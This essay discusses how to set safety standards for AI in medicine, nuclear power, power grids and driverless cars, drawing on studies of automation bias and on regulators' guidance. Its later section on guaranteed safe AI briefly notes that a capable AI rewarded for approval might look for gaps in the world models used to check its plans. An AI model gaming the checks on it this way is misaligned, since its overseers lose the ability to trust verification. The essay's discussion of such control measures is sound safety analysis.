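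Epic replied that customers should tune the model to their hospital before using it, and that the researchers had not done so. Tuning can change the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but moving the threshold does not change the AUC.

Much of the discrepancy probably came from how Epic defined and predicted sepsis. Its definition relied partly on billing codes, and the model's inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. A later Michigan study of about 77,000 hospital stays, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, measured an AUC of 0.62 using only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

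In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. A disclosure document listing the model's inputs, its definition of sepsis and any outside tests could have alerted hospitals to these problems years earlier, though hospitals would still have needed someone who could see why using antibiotic orders as an input was a problem.

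### AI in American health records

The US government soon required such documents. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, its known risks, and how well it performed.

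ONC is now abolishing this requirement through a new rule, HTI-5, which it published on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 28 December, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The rule also removes developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools. ONC had required some information about the source of conventional, non-AI decision support since 2012, according to its proposal in the Federal Register (2025). HTI-5 removes those requirements too, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

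ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination law. The first point is believable, since few doctors will read 31 facts while treating a patient. But Nonalgorithmic notes that some commenters on the proposal said the main readers were the hospital teams who choose and monitor such tools. Many of the tools also fall outside the FDA's device review.

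The Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* notes that the old rule did not cover tools that hospitals built for themselves and left hospitals to interpret the cards. Without the cards, hospitals must still judge the tools, but with less information. Hospitals and clinicians raised this objection, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), and ONC said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

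Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, but small rural hospitals may lack the bargaining power to get them. An opinion article in The Regulatory Review, *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), suggested keeping the disclosures and making them machine-readable, as part of continuous monitoring. That seems a better answer to unread cards than abolishing them. Software could then warn the hospital when, for example, a tool meant for adults received a child's record.

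### When doctors follow wrong advice

A hospital that knows a tool's error rate may still rely on its doctors to catch the errors, but experiments show that doctors often don't. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it is called automation bias.

In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. In the main part of the experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong.

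| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

Real screening software should be wrong less often, and the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers. Other experiments have found smaller effects. Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one.

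Explaining the AI's answer may not help. In a randomised study in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with a highlighted X-ray as an explanation. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians also saw highlighted images that should have revealed that this model was relying on irrelevant features, and the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance.

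Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received advice from a language model with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half received advice without those errors. Diagnostic scores averaged 73.3% in the first group and 84.9% in the second, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The study had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't fully protect the doctors. The EU's AI Act requires developers to help the people who oversee high-risk systems stay aware of automation bias, but on this evidence awareness alone will not prevent it.

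### Showing a confidence score

People could use an AI's confidence score to decide which suggestions to check. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this with 72 online participants, who used an AI's predictions to guess whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw the AI's confidence followed its predictions more when confidence was high and less when it was low, as they should. But seeing the score did not make their guesses more accurate. A low score helps only if the person has knowledge the AI lacks, and here people and the AI tended to do poorly on the same cases.

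Radiologists have information that the AI lacks, including the patient's history. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists an AI's probabilities for findings on chest X-rays. On average, their diagnoses did not improve. The AI helped when its prediction was close to 0% or 100%, but when it was uncertain, the radiologists did worse than they would have without it. They gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI were judging the same image.

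The economists concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have the radiologist use the AI's prediction. This supports referral systems in which the radiologist reads an uncertain case without seeing the AI's prediction.

In an experiment by Jingshu Li and colleagues (2025), participants' confidence in their own answers also moved towards the confidence the AI displayed, and the effect lasted after the AI was no longer involved. Immediate feedback on whether their decisions were right reduced the effect. An overconfident AI may therefore make its users less likely to ask for a second opinion. This risk would be especially high with the chatbots that reported high confidence every time they missed a psychiatric emergency.

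### Hedged answers from chatbots

Most people who use a chatbot see no confidence score, so they can judge how certain it is only from its wording. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) tested hedged wording with 404 participants, who answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

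The uncertainty a model expresses must match its real uncertainty. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how often language models were right when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

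A standard disclaimer cannot help users judge which answers are less reliable, because it is the same for every answer. Sonali Sharma and colleagues found that the share of language models' answers to health questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. This decline may matter less than it seems, since people soon learn to ignore a warning that never changes. But first-time users can at least learn from a disclaimer that the chatbot is not a doctor.

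Honest wording also can't help if the patient and the chatbot misunderstand each other. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to handle medical scenarios with one of three language models or with whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, a company that disclosed only the 95% would mislead its customers about what they could expect. It should test and report how well people do when they use the product.

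### Designs that did better

Making people think before they see the AI's answer can reduce automation bias. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this with 199 participants choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide for themselves first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and others had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who simply received a suggestion and an explanation. They also liked the system less, so a company that designs for customer satisfaction may remove this protection.

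Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer can make them less likely to accept correct advice. When Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. This design is therefore most useful where the AI makes mistakes that the person can recognise, and it could do harm where the AI is much better than the person.

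Another option is to restrict people's choices. Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez had 2,751 participants identify objects in noisy pictures using prediction sets. Those who had to choose from the set did better than those who could ignore it. A doctor could reasonably object to such a restriction, because prediction sets can leave out the right answer much more often for rare conditions than for common ones.

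Warnings during use also work better when there are fewer of them. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many were unimportant, so ignoring them was often sensible, but the habit makes it easier to miss a serious one. A hospital can reduce this problem by setting the alert threshold so that staff have time to act on the alerts they get, but to do that it must know how many alerts each threshold produces.

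### Who is left responsible

Disclosure lowers risk when it leads someone to act differently. A hospital that knows ChestFlag misses 16% of collapsed lungs on portable images can keep portable images out of the program's queue, so that radiologists don't have to remember the figure. A warning about a particular scan can also help if such warnings are right often enough and the doctor has time and a better way to check.

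A general instruction to use clinical judgement doesn't tell doctors where an AI system's errors are concentrated. It makes them responsible for finding those errors without the knowledge the developer has. The National Academies committee observed that medical AI commonly advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient's safety. It noted that this conflicts with many approaches to safety-critical systems, which hold that developers should show before release that a system is safe without relying on a person to step in.

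This arrangement may also make the doctor more likely to lose in court. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed an abnormality. In a case about bleeding in the brain, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, but 73% did so when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. Jurors were more lenient if they learned how often the AI's flags were wrong. A radiologist who fears such a verdict has a reason to accept doubtful flags, which could lead to needless tests for patients.

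Keeping records after release can return some responsibility to the developer. In a Medicare pilot of AI that decides whether to approve treatments in advance, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and review by clinicians raised that to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic. The reviewers therefore reversed about 58% of the AI's refusals. The companies earn part of their fee from the savings on denied care, so they have little incentive to publish such a figure. It became public only because the government had kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued to obtain them.

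## Matching the standard to the use

Proof, output checking, test statistics and referral to a person suit different uses. Five questions usually settle which one a developer needs:

- How bad is the worst error, and can anyone undo it?
- Can testing show that the system fails rarely enough?
- Can someone write down what the system must do, in a form that a program can check?
- Is there a safe state, or time for a person to act?
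- How safe is the present alternative?

Adelard, a safety consultancy that helped Britain's nuclear regulator with two research reports on AI, lists similar considerations: how easily people can detect a failure, how much harm it does and whether the system can recover.

Whether correctness must be guaranteed depends more on the job than on the model. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a small network that identifies the lights wired to an aircraft's computer from their current and voltage. Getting a light's colour wrong is a minor inconvenience. Failing to detect any lights has no effect on safety in the cabin lighting but is hazardous in the emergency lighting. Mistaking another device for a light could start a fire.

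### From answers to a standard

The answers lead to a standard in five steps:

1. Work out the required failure rate from the worst error. Allow for a safe state or a human rescuer only if they will really be available in time.
2. If tests can show that rate in the conditions of use, accept statistical evidence. If a person has time to take over difficult cases, add calibrated referral.
3. If tests can't show it but someone can write the property down, prove the property for the model. If the model is too large for that, prove it for a checker with a safe fallback.
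4. If neither is possible, redesign the system so that less depends on the model. Until then, don't use it.
5. Compare the result with the present alternative. If people are dying because the alternative is poor, a higher failure rate may be acceptable. If the alternative is already very safe, there is little to gain from relaxing the standard.

The table applies these steps to seven uses.

| Use | Worst error | Can tests show the rate? | Can the property be written down? | Safe state or time to act? | Present alternative | Standard that fits |
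|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-control law (airliner) | Loss of the aircraft | No | Mostly | Only with a second controller | Very safe | Verified checker and backup |
| Reactor shutdown | Release of radiation | Only in simulation | Yes | Yes, shutting down | Very safe and simple | Proof of a conventional system; no use yet for AI |
| Power-grid scheduling | Widespread blackout | No | Mostly | Minutes | Reliable | Verified checker |
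| Driverless-car perception | Deaths on the road | For injuries; barely for deaths | No | Usually, stopping | Human drivers | Statistical evidence |
| Screening mammogram | Missed cancer | Yes | No | Days | Radiologists, who also miss cancers | Calibrated referral |
| Hospital deterioration alarm | Missed or late rescue | Yes | No | Often hours | Nurses' regular checks | Statistical evidence from the same hospital |
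| Chatbot advice on a drug dose | Fatal overdose | Partly | Yes, for the dose | Only if someone checks first | Pharmacist or leaflet | Verified checker and referral; no use yet without them |

### Aircraft, reactors and grids

Tests cannot show that an airliner's flight-control law fails catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. Engineers can specify limits on the aircraft's speed, bank and tilt, but full stability proofs for learned controllers still cover only very small systems, so engineers would have to prove a monitor and a backup correct instead. Conventional control laws already work very well, so passengers would gain little from a weaker standard. According to Luettig and colleagues, commercial aircraft contained no AI components in late 2024.

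A proof that covered a full model of the aircraft, including delays, would strengthen the case for a learned control law. Weaker evidence can be enough when less is at stake. At worst, the X8's network could have crashed a 3.8 kg aircraft in an empty field, so test flights with a pilot ready to take over were a reasonable standard.

A reactor's shutdown system compares measurements such as temperature and pressure with fixed limits, and drops the control rods when enough of its sensors agree that a limit has been passed. Engineers can state this rule exactly, review it and prove that the software follows it. Using a neural network instead would make the system harder to check and add nothing it needs. A model might be worth adding if it learned to recognise a dangerous condition that the fixed limits miss. Engineers could then let it start a shutdown but never prevent one. If the model missed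 something, the plant would be no worse off than before, though needless shutdowns would put extra strain on it.

Power grids suit output checking because it is hard to find the cheapest way to run a grid but fairly easy to check a proposed schedule. Suppose two identical lines can carry 500 megawatts each, and an AI proposes to send 800 megawatts through the pair. Each line would carry 400, within its limit. But if one line failed, the other would have to carry all 800 and would disconnect too. Operators want the grid to survive the loss of any single line, so the pair may carry only 500 in total. A conventional program can test the loss of each line and reject the schedule, and the operators can then use a schedule from their existing software instead.

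The check is only as reliable as the operators' information about the grid. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power after a series of line failures. Operators at an Ohio utility had missed the early failures because their alarm software had stopped working without alerting them. The conclusion would also be different for an AI that adjusted thousands of batteries and generators every second, because there would be no time for the full check and nobody can yet prove stability for a learned controller on that scale.

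### Cars and medicine

Driverless-car perception has no usable specification, and the National Academies committee judged verification methods to be orders of magnitude behind current perception models. The safety case therefore has to rely on statistical evidence, which now indicates a large reduction in injuries for one company's cars in the cities where they drive. Engineers can strengthen that case by proving the braking logic correct and adding a laser scanner that detects obstacles without classifying them. The existing evidence would not be enough if the cars moved to a snowy city or to a fast road with nowhere safe to stop.

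Screening mammograms allow days for a second opinion, and standard double reading, the current alternative, found only about three-quarters of the cancers in the Swedish trial. Referring high-risk scans to a second reader therefore suits screening well. The trial's evidence would not be enough to justify a hospital letting the AI clear scans alone.

An alarm for patients who are getting worse can work even if it misses many of them, as long as nurses keep making their usual checks. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues studied such a system at 19 American hospitals in 2020. Nurses working remotely reviewed the alerts before contacting the hospital's staff. After statistical adjustment, patients who reached the alert threshold had a 16% lower death rate within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals where the system was not yet running. The hospitals were not chosen at random, so other changes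 may explain part of the difference. Still, this is better evidence than an accuracy score, because it measures whether patients lived. Missing many patients would no longer be acceptable if a hospital cut back on nurses' checks because it had an alarm, since a missed patient might then have no other protection.

Dose advice is unusual because part of the answer is easy to check. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol syrup to give a child who weighs 12 kg. At 15 mg per kilogram, the dose is 180 mg, which is 7.5 ml of a syrup containing 120 mg in 5 ml. If the chatbot writes 75 ml, a simple program with a table of maximum doses can block the answer. But if the parent has a stronger syrup with 250 mg in 5 ml, the approved 7.5 ml contains 375 mg, about twice the intended dose. The program must ask for the strength and refer the parent to a pharmacist if they can't find it. It must also check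 how often the chatbot says to take a drug. People with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and patients have died after taking it daily.

Without such a checker, a chatbot should not give doses to patients who will act on them immediately, because its stated confidence is a poor indicator of whether it is right. This use would be acceptable if a pharmacist read every answer before the patient saw it and had enough time to check it properly.

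### Nuclear power: what regulators accept

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC), sorts AI systems by how much a failure matters and how independently the AI acts. Its principles are not binding.

| | AI informs a person's decision | AI acts with little or no oversight |
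|---|---|---|
| Failure has little effect on safety | More freedom to use it | Operators must maintain the model and control changes to it |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Someone must check outputs thoroughly before use, for example when AI helps design or maintain safety systems | The AI must work properly, or sturdier systems must contain its failures, for example when AI optimises control or protection |

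The two columns differ mainly in whether anyone can check an output before it takes effect.

The regulators do not ban AI from the most dangerous functions, but they say its use would be very hard to justify where the consequences of failure are severe enough, particularly if conventional equipment cannot prevent them. One reason is that they know of no method for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail. Testers can measure a fixed model's failure rate if they have a representative sample, but nobody has one for reactor accidents, so the regulators' claim holds in practice for the functions where it matters most.

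Reliability must therefore come from the rest of the design. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend putting the simplest possible technology alongside the AI to stop unknown failures from doing harm. If conventional software limits the AI's outputs to a range in which every value is safe, engineers don't need to predict how the AI will fail, and they may conclude that they don't need AI.

#### Failures with indirect effects

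An AI can affect safety even if it isn't connected to a safety system. The regulators give the example of a program that looks for unnecessary maintenance on a plant's turbine. If the operator cuts maintenance on its advice, the turbine may have more unexpected shutdowns, and the reactor's protection system may have to act each time. As with the chemical vessel's feed controller, this raises the standard the protection system must meet.

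They also warn against moving a model to a more important job without new evidence. A camera system that detects fires in an ordinary building may not work as well in a room full of safety equipment, where conditions differ.

Human supervision is difficult too. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it malfunctions, but they cannot do this with a neural network. Like the doctors in the experiments, they may also come to accept the network's output without checking it.

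#### Later guidance

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (September 2025) describes how an operator could introduce AI gradually. The system first gives recommendations while people run the plant as before. If it does well against measures chosen in advance, it may act under supervision, and later perhaps alone. This approach produces evidence at little risk, but mostly about normal operation, because a system could give good advice for ten years without an accident occurring.

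An IAEA report recommends isolating AI from safety-critical systems such as reactor control, but it also discusses AI that controls a reactor within strict limits, and says that an AI used for emergency shutdown should have a manual or automatic backup. The report represents expert opinion rather than a consensus of the agency's member states.

The IAEA also says that explainability usually takes priority over accuracy in safety-critical applications, which favours simple models such as decision trees over deep networks. This makes sense if engineers use the explanations to find faults before the model goes into service. The case for showing explanations to operators is weaker, since explanations did little to help doctors recognise a biased model.

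National regulators do not seem to think they need entirely new rules. The American NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides in 2024 and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification. In Britain, ONR reported in 2024 that no civil nuclear site had used AI in a critical safety or security function. After trial assessments with industry, ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) concluded that operators could safely pursue a wider range of uses under the existing rules. The report is not a formal regulatory position, so an operator would still have to make a case for each use. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international project that worked through a mock safety case for AI that monitors plants in real time.

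American nuclear plants have quickly adopted AI for paperwork. *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by IEEE Spectrum, says that nearly all 94 operating American reactors gained access to AI tools in 2026 and that most have started using them. The tools search documents, draft reports for regulators and find earlier solutions to similar problems. The head of Atomic Canyon, which makes one of these tools, expects people to keep making operating decisions for the foreseeable future.

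Some in government want to go further. At an IAEA meeting in December 2025, Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy suggested that AI could reduce human involvement in managing and running a plant to 5%, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *L’AIEA envisage d’accroître l’efficacité des centrales avec l’IA*. This might fit the regulators' principles if the remaining 5% included every decision that affects safety. Otherwise, the operator would need evidence that the regulators say does not yet exist.

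### When nobody can write the specification

In the hardest uses, the worst error would be catastrophic and nobody can specify the task. An example is a general AI that runs a laboratory, orders materials and writes its own control software. Tests cannot cover everything it might do, and there may be no time to stop it.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues recommend aiming for statistical guarantees, because learned models have no specification to prove (*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, 2023). Engineers would set requirements for the whole system, derive requirements for each part, measure how often the parts fail, and calculate what those failure rates mean for the whole system. This plan is sensible for a car, but for a catastrophe that must almost never happen, it has the same limits as any other testing.

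#### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed in 2024 to build the missing specification. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a system with three parts:

- A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification says which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

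Suppose an AI manages a town's water and plans to close a pumping station for seven days. The reservoir holds 60 million litres. According to the world model, people use at most 10 million litres a day and at least 4 million flow in, so the level falls by at most 6 million a day. After seven days, at least 18 million litres remain. If the specification requires at least 10 million, the plan is provably safe. But the world model leaves out burst pipes. If one loses another 5 million litres a day, the reservoir runs dry on the sixth day, even though the arithmetic was correct.

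The proposal does not require proving how a large neural network works inside. The National Academies committee considers existing methods unable to give meaningful safety guarantees for such models. In the water example, the AI could be any model, because the verifier checks only its plan. ARIA, a British government research agency, launched a £59 million programme under Dalrymple to develop the approach.

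#### Doubts about world models and specifications

In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols and never directly to the physical world. Researchers can model a reservoir, but the dangers that most worry people involve human bodies, societies and other AI systems, for which no model is nearly accurate enough. Even with a good model, researchers would need detailed data about the current state of the world.

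A machine that makes DNA to order could provably meet its specification and still make something harmful. Engineers could prove that it never makes a sequence on a list of known dangerous ones, but to prove that it never makes anything harmful, they would need to predict the effect of every possible sequence on people, animals and crops. An AI could get around the list by finding a dangerous sequence that nobody had included.

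Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to describe everything. It can cover one narrow task, and it can use cautious ranges, as the water model does for rainfall and demand. Nora Ammann, who worked on the 2024 paper, has defended the approach with similar arguments. Supporters also expect AI to help write models and specifications that would take people too long to write themselves, with people reviewing the results. Engineers already rely on imperfect models when they certify bridges and aircraft.

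The comparison with bridges supports only part of the proposal. Engineers have tested their models of steel for over a century. Unlike steel, a capable AI might look for gaps in the models used to check its plans if its developers reward it for getting plans approved.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to depend less on a single world model. The proposed system considers many theories of how the world works and gives weight to cautious ones that still fit the data. Suppose the chance that an action does harm is 1 in 10,000 under one plausible theory and 1 in 50 under another. The system would use 1 in 50, and block the action if that is too high. This protects people only if the system's theories include one close to the truth. It may also block many harmless actions, because a theory that predicts harm is hard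 to rule out with little data.

Guaranteed safe AI looks most promising for tasks such as scheduling a power grid or supplying water, where engineers already have good equations and can list the outcomes they want to avoid. Supporters have not shown that anyone can write an adequate world model for an AI with access to the open internet. Developers can reduce the problem by giving the AI a smaller task with fewer ways to act, but they give up some of the generality that made it attractive.

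### When waiting costs lives

Refusing to use a system until someone proves it safe can also kill people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared two policies for driverless cars. One allowed the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other only once they were 75% or 90% safer. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios they examined, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

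The nuclear regulators accept a similar argument on a smaller scale. Workers handle some radioactive material through gloves fixed to the wall of a sealed box. A robot with AI that took over this work might damage the box, but CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that this risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers would avoid. They still advise designers to plan for recovery if the AI fails.

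As with the crash statistics, the argument needs a fair comparison. The alternative to a chatbot, for example, may be a pharmacist or nobody at all. The argument is also much stronger for a glove box than for reactor shutdown, where existing equipment is so reliable that replacing it could save very few lives.

#### Failures shared by a whole fleet

Averages can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose two million driverless taxis each cover 50,000 miles a year, or 100 billion miles in total. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 1,090 deaths over that distance. If the taxis are 80% safer in ordinary driving, they would cause about 218 deaths a year, 872 fewer than human drivers.

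But all the taxis run the same software. Suppose a faulty update could make one taxi in 200 crash fatally, killing 10,000 people before anyone stopped the fleet. If this happened more often than about once every 11 years, the taxis would kill more people than they saved.

Human drivers make many mistakes, but they don't all start making the same one at once, as the cars in a fleet could. We can learn very little about this risk from the fleet's mileage. A billion miles of driving contains many chances for an ordinary crash, but a year of operation is roughly one trial for a disaster that affects every car at once. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of such a disaster is below the break-even point of 8.7%, the company would need about 33 years without one.

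Such failures have already happened. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airlines. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and some of Waymo's taxis stopped in the road. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that the blackout caused a surge of requests. Although stopping may be safe for a single car, many cars stopping at once can block an ambulance.

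Companies can reduce the risk without waiting for a proof. If the taxi company first installed the faulty update on 1% of its cars and stopped when they crashed, about 100 people would die instead of 10,000. The taxis would then prevent more deaths than they caused unless this happened more than eight times a year. However, gradual release only catches faults that appear quickly, not those that stay hidden until a blackout, a cyberattack or a particular date affects every car at once. For those, the company needs a way to stop the cars without relying on the same software, and cities may want more than one supplier.

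The same concern applies to medical advice, because a chatbot that gets a dose wrong can repeat the mistake to everyone who asks until someone notices, while a pharmacist who misremembers it can harm only the people who ask that pharmacist. Even where patients have no pharmacist and the chatbot is right more often than they would be by guessing, its developer needs to monitor its answers and be able to withdraw it within hours.
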